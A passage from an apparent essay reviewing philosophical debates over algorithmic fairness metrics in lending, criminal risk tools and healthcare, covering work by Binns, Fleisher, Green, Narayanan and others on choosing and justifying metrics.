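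After choosing a metric, an auditor must also choose how to compare the groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that it can matter whether the auditor subtracts the groups' rates or divides them. The lender in the original table approved 90% of group A's repayers and 70% of group B's. The difference is 20 percentage points whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The ratio changes, however, because group A's repayers were about 1.3 times as likely to be approved, while group B's were three times as likely to be refused. A rule that allowed ratios of up to 1.5 would therefore pass the lender if the auditor compared approvals but fail it if the auditor compared refusals.

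### Could one theory of fairness settle it?

Anyone who thinks fairness is a single thing will reject the idea that "fairness" is a placeholder. The philosopher John Broome, for example, holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. In 2022 Sune Holm argued that a class of metrics, including equal error rates, is an application of Broome's theory to algorithms.

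In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi reply that in this context Broome's theory requires equal chances for individuals, which the metrics do not provide. A lender can approve 80% of the repayers in each group even if some of them had no chance of a loan and others were certain to get one. *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* also finds serious flaws in Holm's version, but tries to defend the idea that Broome's theory can help.

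This exchange weakens the placeholder claim by showing that people can use "fairness" in a more definite sense. It does little to justify the metrics, because people who start from the same theory still disagree about whether it supports equal error rates. Anyone who has a theory must still explain how it connects to a statistic.

### Individual and group fairness

A list of hard questions doesn't help a developer much in choosing a metric. Binns came closer to an answer in a later paper about an apparent conflict between group and individual measures of fairness. The metrics discussed so far are all group measures, which compare one group with another. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and others proposed in 2012, requires similar treatment for people who are similar in the ways that matter to the decision.

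In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) argues that it is a mistake to describe disagreements like the following as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. Suppose an employer finds that its model favours men and adjusts it to invite more women to interviews. A man who loses his place objects that women with very similar qualifications were invited. The adjustment appears to make the process fairer between groups but less fair to him, and researchers have designed many methods for balancing the two kinds of fairness.

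Judging whether the man and the women were similarly qualified requires first deciding what counts as similar. A college might conclude that applicants from a disadvantaged group score 100 points lower on the SAT because of the adversity they face, and so treat a 1500 from that group as equivalent to a 1600 from another. That is a measure of individual fairness, but it leads to the same kind of complaint from applicants with higher raw scores. According to Binns, the real disagreement is about why the groups differ, and each explanation has a matching measure in both families.

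| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare people on their scores as they stand | Calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust scores for group membership, then compare | Demographic parity |

Binns says the second explanation could also support equal error rates, another group measure. He also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. A model gives everyone with the same features the same result, however finely it measures similarity. A judge who considered each case on its own merits might notice something about a person that nobody had thought to record.

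The paper shows that individual and group fairness are not opposing principles. The table is a less reliable guide to choosing a metric, because explaining a disparity doesn't determine what to do about it. In Binns's example of a bank, women's records look worse than men's because clerks have been more lenient about men's late payments, and because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. He proposes adjusting women's records for both. The clerks' leniency made the records misleading, so correcting for it should make the predictions more accurate. But the expenses may make it harder to repay, and ignoring them could give women loans they can't afford. Subsidised childcare or a more flexible repayment schedule might help them more.

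People can favour calibration without thinking that existing disparities are harmless, as Hedden does. Someone can believe that a gap in reoffending results from injustice and still want a court's estimates to be right, because they think the remedy lies in schools and policing.

Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, builds on Binns and Walzer but starts from the harm instead of the cause of the disparity. Michelson argues that developers should first identify the relevant area of social life, then list the harms that could arise there, and only then look for a metric that measures one of them. Predicting reoffending from arrests and predicting illness from healthcare costs are technically similar, since both use a poor substitute for the outcome being predicted. But the first raises questions about equal treatment by the law and the second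 about access to medicine, so the same metric may not suit both.

To show that this can lead to a metric that compares no groups at all, Michelson considers pricing software that learns to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Economists who simulate such markets already use a suitable measure:

(average profit − profit under competition) / (profit under monopoly − profit under competition)

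A result of 0 means the market is fully competitive, and 1 means customers pay as much as they would pay a monopolist. The harm falls on all customers, so equalising it between groups would not remove it.

The example works well because economists already know what a competitive price is, but there is no comparable baseline for how many innocent people a court may jail. Michelson also admits to having no systematic way of listing the harms in a given area, and thinks no formula can rank conflicting values. The approach does offer a way to reject a metric, because a developer who can't name the harm it measures has no good reason to use it.

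### Luck and choice in the records

To follow the luck egalitarian advice, a developer would have to sort the information about each person into things they chose and things they didn't, and few records allow this. An address doesn't show whether someone stayed in a neighbourhood out of loyalty or because they couldn't afford to move. A criminal record reflects what a person did, but also how heavily the police patrolled the area.

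The college's 100-point adjustment has the same weakness. It might be about right on average, but it would give too much to applicants from the disadvantaged group who had an easy time and too little to those who had a very hard one. Binns suggests that colleges could settle for a rough consensus about such figures, and acknowledges that others could rightly challenge it. He also notes that some critics doubt whether any feature is unaffected by oppressive social structures. If they are right, the developer cannot classify any feature as "chosen".

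These difficulties are a problem for any attempt to turn luck egalitarianism into a metric, but not for Binns's overall argument, because he makes the same point himself in step 4.

Binns's claim about COMPAS is harder to defend. Luck egalitarians judge whole lives, so they need not insist that each decision ignore bad luck. Suppose a defendant is dangerous because of a terrible childhood. A luck egalitarian could want the court to ignore the childhood, but could also accept that the court should detain the defendant to protect others, while insisting that society make up for the disadvantage in some other way.

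In a 2021 talk, *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, Binns asked whether developers should turn principles meant for whole societies into constraints on classifiers. One of his concerns was "fallacies of composition", or mistaken inferences from the parts of something to the whole. A society could contain many systems that each satisfy a fairness metric and still be very unequal, and some unequal decisions could be acceptable if other institutions compensated for them. He also asked whether accuracy is the kind of good that justice requires anyone to distribute. Using a metric that equalises accuracy presupposes that it is, but most people care about accuracy because of what happens to them when a prediction is wrong.

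### What survives reasonable disagreement

Binns has proposed a limit on which metrics a lender can choose, even if the choice depends on disputed questions. The limit is based on an idea in political philosophy called public reason. An organisation that makes decisions by algorithm should be able to justify them by standards that all reasonable people could accept, including the people it decides about. The standards have to be shared because holding the organisation to account would be a formality if it only had to meet its own, and a single objector could condemn even the most careful system if anyone affected could impose theirs.

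This rules out some justifications. Suppose landlords in a town used to favour tenants of one religion, and a letting agency removes that bias from the data before training a model. Tenants who lose their old advantage can't reasonably complain, because not everybody could accept their religion as a reason to prefer them. A bank would also fail the test if it could justify a refusal only by saying that its software had produced it.

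Public reason helps less in choosing between the main metrics. Binns includes equality of opportunity among the principles that might be acceptable to everyone, but people who accept the phrase disagree about whether Ruth has a complaint. Equal error rates and calibration both have careful, well-informed defenders. The choice between them has to be made some other way, and Narayanan looks to democratic politics.

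Even so, people with different theories can agree about particular cases. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) imagine software that detects serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Without it, trained staff find 90% of cases. The software finds 97% in an ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would object to the new inequality. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everybody has enough could welcome the software, because it improves care for both groups.

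Now suppose the software finds only 89% of cases in group M. The strict egalitarian still objects. The person who wants everyone to have enough now objects too, because group M's care has fallen below the accepted standard. A utilitarian would point out that the clinic could do more good by using the software only for other patients. Even a libertarian could object, because patients are entitled to expect the usual standard of care and giving them less amounts to deceiving them.

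These theories agree on a minimum, the 90% that patients could already expect. The software violates equal opportunity in both versions, so that metric does not track this minimum.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue, more controversially, that in laws, guidelines and public campaigns, calling an algorithm biased is a demand that someone change it, and that people should make such demands only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them. They count disagreement as reasonable only if both sides reason soundly and have equally good evidence. When people do reasonably disagree, they think the least demanding theory should prevail.

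Muralidharan and colleagues apply this to a version of the eye disease case in which discrimination at work keeps many members of group M from attending screening. Group M makes up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those referred to a specialist. Of every 1,000 people with the disease who attend screening, 73 are from group M. The software that finds 97% of cases in group M would find about 71 of them, up from 66. It would also find all 927 of the others, up from 834. Group M's share of referrals would fall to 7.1%, so the software would worsen an unjust disparity while helping everyone who is screened. Muralidharan and colleagues think that people can reasonably disagree about whether a doctor who uses it does anything wrong, because a diagnostic tool can't be expected to solve discrimination at work. They conclude that critics should not call the software biased in public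 settings of this kind.

The verdict is plausible here, because members of M would get better care with the software than without it. The general rule is harder to accept. Suppose a bank's accurate model refuses more applicants from a minority because discrimination has kept their incomes low, and suppose reasonable people disagree about whether this is wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues would ask the critics not to press their demand, since they cannot justify it to everyone. Binns's version of public reason puts the burden of justification on the bank, which cannot justify its model to everyone either. Public justification is required because nobody should use power over others to impose a disputed moral view on them. The bank has more power over its applicants than most critics have over the bank, so the requirement should apply to the bank at least as strictly.

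## What satisfying a metric can and cannot show

A bank that satisfies a fairness metric will probably want to advertise that, even if it can't justify the metric to everyone. How much this should reassure people depends on what the metric is for. Researchers have treated fairness metrics as definitions of fairness, necessary conditions for it, evidence of it, and constraints on how developers build a predictor.

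### Four roles for a metric

If a metric defines fairness, a system is fair exactly when it satisfies the metric. Computer scientists often call their metrics "definitions", though few would defend the claim that they literally are. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, complain that many papers still call an algorithm fair whenever it satisfies the chosen metric. Companies do the same. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone.

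A weaker claim is that satisfying a metric is necessary for fairness. Violating the metric would then show that a system is unfair, but a system that satisfies it may still be unfair. If fairness requires equal error rates, ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS was biased follows from its figures. Hedden uses the coin example to argue that no metric, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness.

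Developers use a metric as a constraint when they look for the most accurate predictor that satisfies it, as in the 2016 post-processing method. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that this practice assumes that satisfying the metric is enough for fairness. But developers can have good reason to impose a constraint that doesn't guarantee fairness, just as a town can have good reason to impose a speed limit that doesn't guarantee safe driving.

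Hellman treats gaps in error rates as evidence of unfairness, as did Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds. They write in their conclusion that satisfying their criterion "should not be considered a conclusive proof of fairness", and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They offer it as a way to find problems for people who know the field to investigate. Hardt went further in a later textbook with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. As Narayanan summarises it, metrics are at best diagnostics, and nobody should treat them as constraints.

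### How strong the evidence is

Fleisher gives the fullest defence of the evidence view. Counterexamples show that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Suppose a city knows that Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint in their homes. Lead can poison children and removing it is cheap, so the city's software gives every house the top score of 10 and recommends treating them all. The scores are not calibrated, because a 10 means a higher chance of lead for a Black homeowner than for a white one, but the city has treated nobody unfairly. Conversely, a bank that practises redlining can have calibrated scores while discriminating on purpose. Calibration can still be evidence of fairness, just as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt without being necessary or sufficient for it.

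The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often unfair systems produce it than fair ones:

odds of unfairness after finding a gap = odds before × Pr(gap | unfair) / Pr(gap | fair)

Suppose an auditor thinks a lender is as likely to be fair as unfair, and expects 80% of unfair lenders but only 20% of fair ones to have a large gap in true positive rates. Finding the gap raises the auditor's probability that the lender is unfair from 50% to 80%.

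Further facts can defeat this evidence in two ways. The auditor might learn that group A contains so many very safe applicants that 80% of fair lenders in this position would have such a gap too. The gap would then no longer be evidence of unfairness, which philosophers call undercutting defeat. In rebutting defeat, the auditor might instead find stronger evidence that the lender is fair, such as loan files showing that applicants with the same records always got the same decision.

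Fleisher thinks COMPAS is a case of rebutting defeat, in which unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence of fairness that calibration provides, because the errors decide who goes to jail needlessly. This is hard to reconcile with another of Fleisher's examples, a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. Fleisher says unequal false positive rates are no evidence of unfairness in that case, because a fair and calibrated score would produce them whenever repayment rates differ between groups. The same reasoning applies to COMPAS, since rearrest rates differ between groups. Fleisher replies that rearrest rates differ because of injustice, so the gap in false positive rates is still evidence of something unfair. But then the gap is evidence about policing and economic opportunity more than about the tool, and the rearrest rates alone would have provided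 that evidence.

Chance can also produce a gap. If a lender really approves 80% of a group's borrowers who repay, but only 20 of those borrowers are in the test data, the measured rate will be 70% or lower about one time in five. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends statistical tests that take account of group size, because a fixed limit on the gap raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. It also warns that biases can cancel out. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, and so approve men and women at the same rate while judging them by different standards.

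Loi and colleagues take a position between Fleisher's and the stronger views. They think satisfying a metric can be necessary for fairness in some settings but not in others, and that equal error rates are required when a city gives out cash to keep children in school. Fleisher objects that a school could deliberately give more of the money to Black children to redress past wrongs, and that this would be fair even though it violated the metric. Opponents of affirmative action would disagree. Fleisher's other counterexample, giving the money to every child, fails because the true positive rate and the false positive rate would both be 100% in every group, which satisfies equalised odds.

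### Why evidence makes a poor target

Changing the evidence of a problem does not necessarily change the problem. Fleisher borrows the term "news management" for changing only the evidence, and illustrates it with a practice invented by the novelist Terry Pratchett of hitting people on the head with a hammer to give them the skull shape of someone more intelligent.

A lender can do something similar with equalised odds. Suppose each group has 500 applicants who would repay and 500 who would default, and the lender predicts less accurately for group B because its records on that group are poorer. It then reverses a randomly chosen quarter of its decisions about group A.

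| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved (of 500) | 450 | 350 | 350 |
| Defaulters approved (of 500) | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| **True positive rate** | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| **Mistakes** | 100 | 300 | 300 |

The lender now satisfies equalised odds exactly, but only by levelling down, and group B's records are as poor as ever. The gap between the groups' rates, which would have led an auditor to those records, is gone. If every lender had to equalise its rates, fair and unfair lenders would all pass, so passing would no longer help to tell them apart.

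Fleisher's example is a version of COMPAS that equalises false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. By ProPublica's counts, about 318 more white people who did not reoffend would be labelled higher-risk, and the 805 Black people wrongly given that label would keep it.

Enforcing a metric can still do good indirectly. The lender in the table makes 200 extra mistakes to satisfy the metric, which gives it a reason to improve its records on group B. This incentive was part of the original case for equalised odds. It works if better records cost the lender less than the mistakes, and if someone checks how the lender satisfied the metric. Fleisher also accepts that enforcing a metric can be a real remedy when the training data caused the bias and the main harm comes from the algorithm.

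### What happens to borrowers afterwards

Even an honest attempt to satisfy a metric can harm the people it is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a group that included Hardt, modelled what loans do to borrowers' later credit scores. In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is

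c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. If repaying adds 50 points and defaulting costs 100, a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is choosier than this, because a default costs it the whole loan while a repayment earns only interest. Suppose it needs an 80% chance to make a profit. A bank that cares only about profit then never lowers a group's average score, but it refuses people with chances between 67% and 80%, whom a loan would help on average.

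This invented example shows how equal opportunity can help or harm. Group B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. Group A is much larger, so the bank keeps its lending to group A unchanged and raises group B's true positive rate to match group A's.

| Group B's true positive rate | Loans to group B | Average change in group B's scores |
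|---|---|---|
| 29% (profit only) | 200 | +7.0 |
| 52% | 400 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 874 | −2.4 |

Group B does better under equal opportunity than under profit-seeking if the rate it has to match is between 29% and 60%. Above 60% it does worse, and above about 83% its average score falls, because the bank is lending to too many people who will default. Liu and colleagues prove that such over-lending can happen when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

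Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of group B are almost certain to repay and the rest are almost certain to default. The bank approves only that 30%, which includes nearly everyone in the group who would repay. Suppose group A has more good borrowers, but also many middling ones whom the bank refuses. Some of those would have repaid, so group A may have a lower true positive rate than group B even though its approval rate is higher. The bank may then close the gap partly by refusing reliable people in group B.

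Liu and colleagues found cases in which equal opportunity helps a group that demographic parity harms, and cases of the reverse. Both metrics are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it is then lending that group too little. They suggest instead choosing the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good model of how loans affect people. It also relies on another moral proxy. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that the study uses credit scores to stand for financial well-being. Someone who borrows to pay for an operation and then defaults has a worse score, but may still be better off.

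Later work has mostly confirmed the warning. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), a central finding in this literature is that enforcing a metric in each round of decisions may not produce fairness over time, and may harm the disadvantaged group. The paper's own results are more encouraging. A loan to someone just below the bank's break-even point costs it very little, and if the person repays, the bank has a better customer next time. When such loans leave borrowers less costly to the bank, on average, than refusals would, a bank that gives fairness little weight could give it more and, once borrowers return, be at least as well off itself, with outcomes at least as fair.

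That result holds for a kind of fairness that never makes loans harder to get. If the bank may also close gaps by refusing more applicants from the advantaged group, the result requires that the bank's gains on one group outweigh its losses on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that equal opportunity can give perverse results over time, because the metric counts a refusal as an error only if the person would have had the good outcome. If a hospital turns away patients who would have responded to treatment, and they deteriorate until treatment would no longer work, they stop counting as errors, so the harm can raise the hospital's true positive rate.

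### Aiming at the statistics of an ideal world

Fazelpour and Lipton trace such failures to a way of reasoning that political philosophers call ideal theory, which means describing a perfectly just society and judging the real one by its distance from that. In non-ideal theory, philosophers start from an actual injustice and ask what causes it and who should put it right. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on fairness metrics as small-scale ideal theory, because researchers decide what statistics a fair world would produce, then adjust a predictor until its statistics match.

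They argue that this misses some injustices. A judge who denied parole to everyone would satisfy equalised odds while violating the rights of many prisoners. It can also lead to bad remedies. Lipton and others had used real data from a graduate computer science programme to study methods that equalise admission rates for men and women without using applicants' gender. The methods favoured people in subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, and so penalised women in machine learning, a subfield with fewer women. Finally, a gap doesn't show who ought to act. If schools caused it, an employer still needs to know how much of the gap it is responsible for closing.

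The first and last objections apply fully to equal opportunity. The admissions example applies less well, because the problem there came from forbidding the methods to use gender. The 2016 method uses group membership directly, so it does not need substitutes for it.

Fazelpour and Lipton also read the impossibility theorems as confirming that we live in an unjust world, where no single decision maker can remove every disparity by changing its predictions. That reading fits COMPAS, but the theorems apply equally to a disease that is more common in women for purely biological reasons.

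### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, starts from a risk tool that never makes a mistake. Such a tool would satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. By ProPublica's counts, it would also label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants higher risk. If courts detained everyone with that label, they would jail Black people more often for living in conditions that discrimination had created. Green calls the usual approach to fairness "formal" because it is confined to the moment of decision.

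Under Green's "substantive" alternative, reformers first ask whether a disparity reflects social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers should consider policies that reduce the difference in risk, such as better schooling and housing, and changes to what happens to people judged risky. For example, a court could offer them support or stop detaining people accused of minor offences. Reformers should ask whether an algorithm would help only after considering these changes. Some American states already use one to clear old criminal records.

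This is good advice for a legislature, but "escape" is too strong a word, because Green's proposal makes the choice of metric matter less without removing it. As long as the groups' risks differ, a judge deciding a case tomorrow faces the same conflict between metrics. Replacing jail with support makes mistakes much less harmful, but if there are too few places, someone still has to predict who needs them most, and those predictions will have error rates.

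Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, similarly complains that most metrics encode the decision maker's interests. An employer that wants profitable managers might refuse to promote people who care for elderly relatives, and an economist could call this unbiased because it maximises profit. Kasy would judge an algorithm by its effects on people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off. Equal opportunity differs from maximising profit, since it costs money to a lender whose predictions are imperfect. But a lender that picks out exactly the profitable borrowers always satisfies it, and in that case Kasy's and Green's criticisms both apply.

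### Whether fairness belongs to institutions

Narayanan thinks it is a category error to judge whether an algorithm is fair by its statistics, because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes decisions. That system, which Narayanan calls an "algorithmic bureaucracy", includes the officials who use the algorithm, the policies they follow and the appeals they allow.

After Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the tool was no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded to it by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban counties changed less. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. The tool's error rates could not have revealed the disparity, because it came from how judges used the scores.

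Narayanan also gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores applicants from videos, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score. Narayanan has called such products "elaborate random number generators". A random number generator would satisfy equalised odds, because it would give everyone the same chance of being selected, whatever their group or ability.

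One part of a system can be unfair on its own, so "category error" still overstates the case. A marking scheme that took five points off every woman's exam would be unfair, and we can say so before examining the rest of the college. The college might correct the marks later, so the fairness of one part doesn't settle the fairness of the whole. Asking about the part alone is therefore incomplete, but it is still meaningful. Stevenson also found the problem in Kentucky by comparing outcomes between groups, though she compared court decisions rather than software outputs.

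Narayanan's other main claim is that democratic politics, meaning public debate as well as elections, should decide how much disparity is acceptable. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery based, it said, on cost and efficiency. Journalists found that a Black resident's chance of having an eligible address was less than half that of a white resident. Researchers could devise a metric to support almost any view of how far Amazon should have gone to correct this. Narayanan thinks scholars should try to change public opinion instead of settling the matter among themselves. He warns that the public will fiercely resist a standard it dislikes, however well philosophers defend it.

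This is persuasive about who has the authority to set a standard for everyone and which standards will last, but it doesn't follow that whatever the public accepts is fair. A majority might tolerate a disparity because the burden falls on a minority, which is one reason countries have anti-discrimination laws. Public debate also needs evidence. People could argue about Amazon's delivery map only because journalists had compared its coverage by race.

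### What comparing groups has exposed

The best reply to these critics is that comparisons between groups have uncovered problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. COMPAS is the clearest case for error rates. Outsiders could not inspect its formula, and its overall accuracy differed little between groups. By ProPublica's count, its predictions were wrong for 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants. The reporters found the disparity only when they separated false positives from false negatives.

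The critics largely accept this. Fazelpour and Lipton call many of the metrics useful diagnostics. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of disparities with several repairs. For example, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He adds that such successes are rare, and that companies have been much more willing to fix a statistical disparity than to give people a way to appeal.

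Comparing groups can lead to a better remedy than equalising the numbers. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients to whom the hospital algorithm gave the same score. This led them to the underlying fault, which was that the algorithm used costs as its target, and the manufacturer could then change the target.

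## How to choose a metric for a particular system

A court or bank that wants to compare groups must choose which rate to compare. Researchers have published several procedures for making that choice. Most start from facts about the decision and end with a formula, but they differ in how they handle the moral judgements involved.

### Decision trees

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. The user answers a series of questions and ends at a metric. These are the main branches:

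| Question | Answer | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy aim to boost an underprivileged group? | Yes | Demographic parity, or equal numbers from each group |
| Should the metric reflect different base rates? | No | Demographic parity |
| Are the recorded outcomes reliable? | No | Demographic parity |
| Does a positive prediction punish people or help them? | Punishes | Predictive parity or calibration |
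| | Helps | Equal opportunity, equalised odds or equal false positive rates |

Some branches end at conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as hours worked. Developers can also record a reason for each answer, so that outsiders can see exactly where they disagree with the developers.

The advice to use demographic parity when recorded outcomes are unreliable is doubtful. Errors in the records count against any metric that relies on them, but they don't show that every group should be selected at the same rate. In the hospital case, where costs were a poor record of need, demographic parity would have given Black patients fewer places than the biased algorithm did.

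*FairCompass* (2023), which builds the tree into a software tool, reports that a user who applies it to the COMPAS data can reasonably arrive at demographic parity. Its developers warn against assuming that the tree's answer is always correct.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, shows how a well-meaning user of a decision tree can choose the wrong metric. A bank wants to give an underprivileged group better access to credit, so it answers yes to the question about policy and arrives at demographic parity. But simulations by Liu and colleagues had shown that parity can leave such a group with many loans it can't repay. With the same aim, the bank could have answered the questions differently and arrived at equal false positive rates. The tree sets out the choices clearly, but the user still needs a reason for each answer.

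### Checking a metric against a principle

Philosophers have proposed that developers who already have a moral principle in mind check whether a system could satisfy the metric while violating the principle, or the reverse. If either is possible, the metric can't stand in for the principle everywhere.

Equalised odds fails both parts of the test when the principle is careers open to talents. Suppose members of a disadvantaged group are more likely than others to be qualified for a graduate programme, and the admissions software rejects some of the group's promising applicants to keep the error rates equal. The software satisfies the metric but turns people away because of their group.

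In the opposite case, an employer uses an accurate test, but other employers discriminate against a minority, so many qualified members of that minority are still looking for work.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 190 of 300 | 55 of 150 |
| of these, passed | 180 (95%) | 45 (82%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 110 | 95 |
| of these, passed | 20 (18%) | 5 (5%) |
| Share of passes that go to qualified people | 90% | 90% |

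The employer judges everyone on merit, and a pass means the same in both groups, but the error rates differ. The philosophers who devised the example think the test is fair, partly because the difference in error rates helps people whom other employers have treated badly. That reason goes beyond the formal principle of careers open to talents, so someone who accepts only that principle would have to defend the test on its accuracy alone.

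They also examine counterfactual fairness, which requires each person to get the same prediction they would have got as a member of another group. This metric can conflict with the view that everyone should have a chance to become qualified, though it seems to suit that view. Suppose a law school admits only applicants who took a pre-law course, and one of two racially integrated colleges never offered it. The metric is satisfied because race makes no difference to who gets in, although half the applicants may have had no chance to take the course. An internship might instead require Spanish, which every applicant could have studied at school. Hispanic applicants who grew up speaking it do better because of their background, which violates the metric even though everyone had a chance to learn the language.

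These counterexamples count only against using a metric in similar situations, so a developer can ask whether their system resembles any of them. The test also lets people with different moral theories work together, but only if they agree on a principle for the case.

### Starting from the worst-off

Buijsman avoids that problem by adopting one theory, Rawls's. Following its difference principle, Buijsman looks for the kind of error that does the most harm to the worst-off and compares the rate of that error across groups.

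Buijsman picks the false positive rate for loans, because a loan that someone can't repay leaves them in debt. For lung cancer diagnosis, the choice is the false negative rate, provided that doctors check a positive result before starting treatment. Jobs and education come under Rawls's separate principle of fair equality of opportunity, and for these Buijsman prefers demographic parity or its conditional version. Buijsman also recommends treating poor people as a separate group, since they may be worse off than any group defined by race or sex.

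Wielinga's *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* gives a different reason for equalizing false positive rates in software that flags benefit claimants for fraud checks. The paper argues that benefits should go to those who need them, so wrongly withholding them is a very serious harm.

Buijsman illustrates the method with a study of mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. A fairness method reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4 percentage points to 1.46, and the number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But their average loan fell by 36%, and the false positive rate for all applicants more than quadrupled. Buijsman would judge this trade-off by whether the extra good loans helped Black borrowers more than the extra bad ones hurt them, but the study doesn't give the figures needed to do so.

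The method gives a clear reason for caring about one error more than another, but the difference principle doesn't support equalising the rate of that error. The principle concerns how well off the worst-off are, and a bank could equalise false positive rates by making more bad loans to rich people. Under that principle, the bank should choose whichever lending policy leaves its poorest applicants best off. Buijsman accepts that the metric may not lead to the best policy overall, and that the effects on people's welfare are hard to estimate.

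In Loi and Christen's method, users score each system on six moral principles and weight the scores by how likely they think each principle is to be true, so that the choice doesn't rely on one theory. Buijsman objects that nobody has a principled way to set the scores or the weights.

### Benefit, claim, groups and pattern

The most complete framework comes from Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. It extends the idea of fair equality of chances, and its users make four choices:

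- how much each decision benefits or harms the person it affects (U);
- which groups to compare (A);
- what gives one person a stronger claim than another to that benefit (J);
- what pattern of distribution between the groups is just.

The benefit can depend on both the decision, D, and the outcome, Y, so the simplest version has four values to fill in. If the just pattern is equality, people with the same claim must get the same average benefit in each group, which is also the condition in fair equality of chances.

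In the earlier table, the lender approves 720 of the 800 people in group A who would repay. If a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, a refusal is worth 0, and only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, then the average benefit among those with a claim is 0.9. This is group A's true positive rate, and requiring the same average in group B gives equal opportunity. Different assumptions about what a decision is worth or who has a claim produce other metrics.

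| What the benefit depends on | Who has an equal claim | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Everyone | Demographic parity |
| The decision | Everyone with Y = 1 | Equal opportunity |
| The decision | Everyone with the same outcome | Equalised odds |
| The outcome | Everyone who gets a positive decision | Predictive parity |

The size of the benefit does not matter as long as it is the same for both groups. But if a loan is worth twice as much to people in group B, approving 45% of group B's repayers gives them the same average benefit as approving 90% of group A's repayers. A lender that only had to equalize average benefit could then refuse most of the people who would gain the most from a loan.

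Equality is only one possible pattern. Under maximin, the decision maker chooses the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarians add up the groups' benefits but give extra weight to the worst-off group. Sufficientarians require every group's average benefit, E(U), to reach some minimum, t:

E(U | J = j, A = a) ≥ t, for every group a

Baumann and colleagues show why this matters with an invented cancer drug. It cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer serious side effects. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, and a patient with side effects loses 0.8. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p can therefore expect to lose 0.8(1 − p) if treated. This is less than 0.4 only when p is above a half, and the hospital already treats exactly those patients.

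Minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects because the clinical trials did not represent them properly, so fewer of them get the drug. Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat more of them. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.56 years with treatment and 0.4 without it. Under maximin, the hospital would leave such patients untreated.

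The drug example also counts against the popular rule that demographic parity is right whenever injustice or faulty measurement has caused the difference between groups. Neglect by researchers caused the difference in that example, yet parity would make the neglected patients sicker. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine the rule by separating people's innate potential, the abilities they go on to develop, and the records of those abilities. Unequal schooling creates differences between potential and ability, while a biased test creates differences between ability and the records. They conclude that knowing whether such differences are just is not enough to decide whether to require parity.

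The framework includes no method for making any of the four choices, and benefits are hard to quantify. The framework also compares averages, which can hide large differences within a group. Its main advantage is that someone who objects to a metric can say which of the four choices they reject.

### One score used to detain people and to support them

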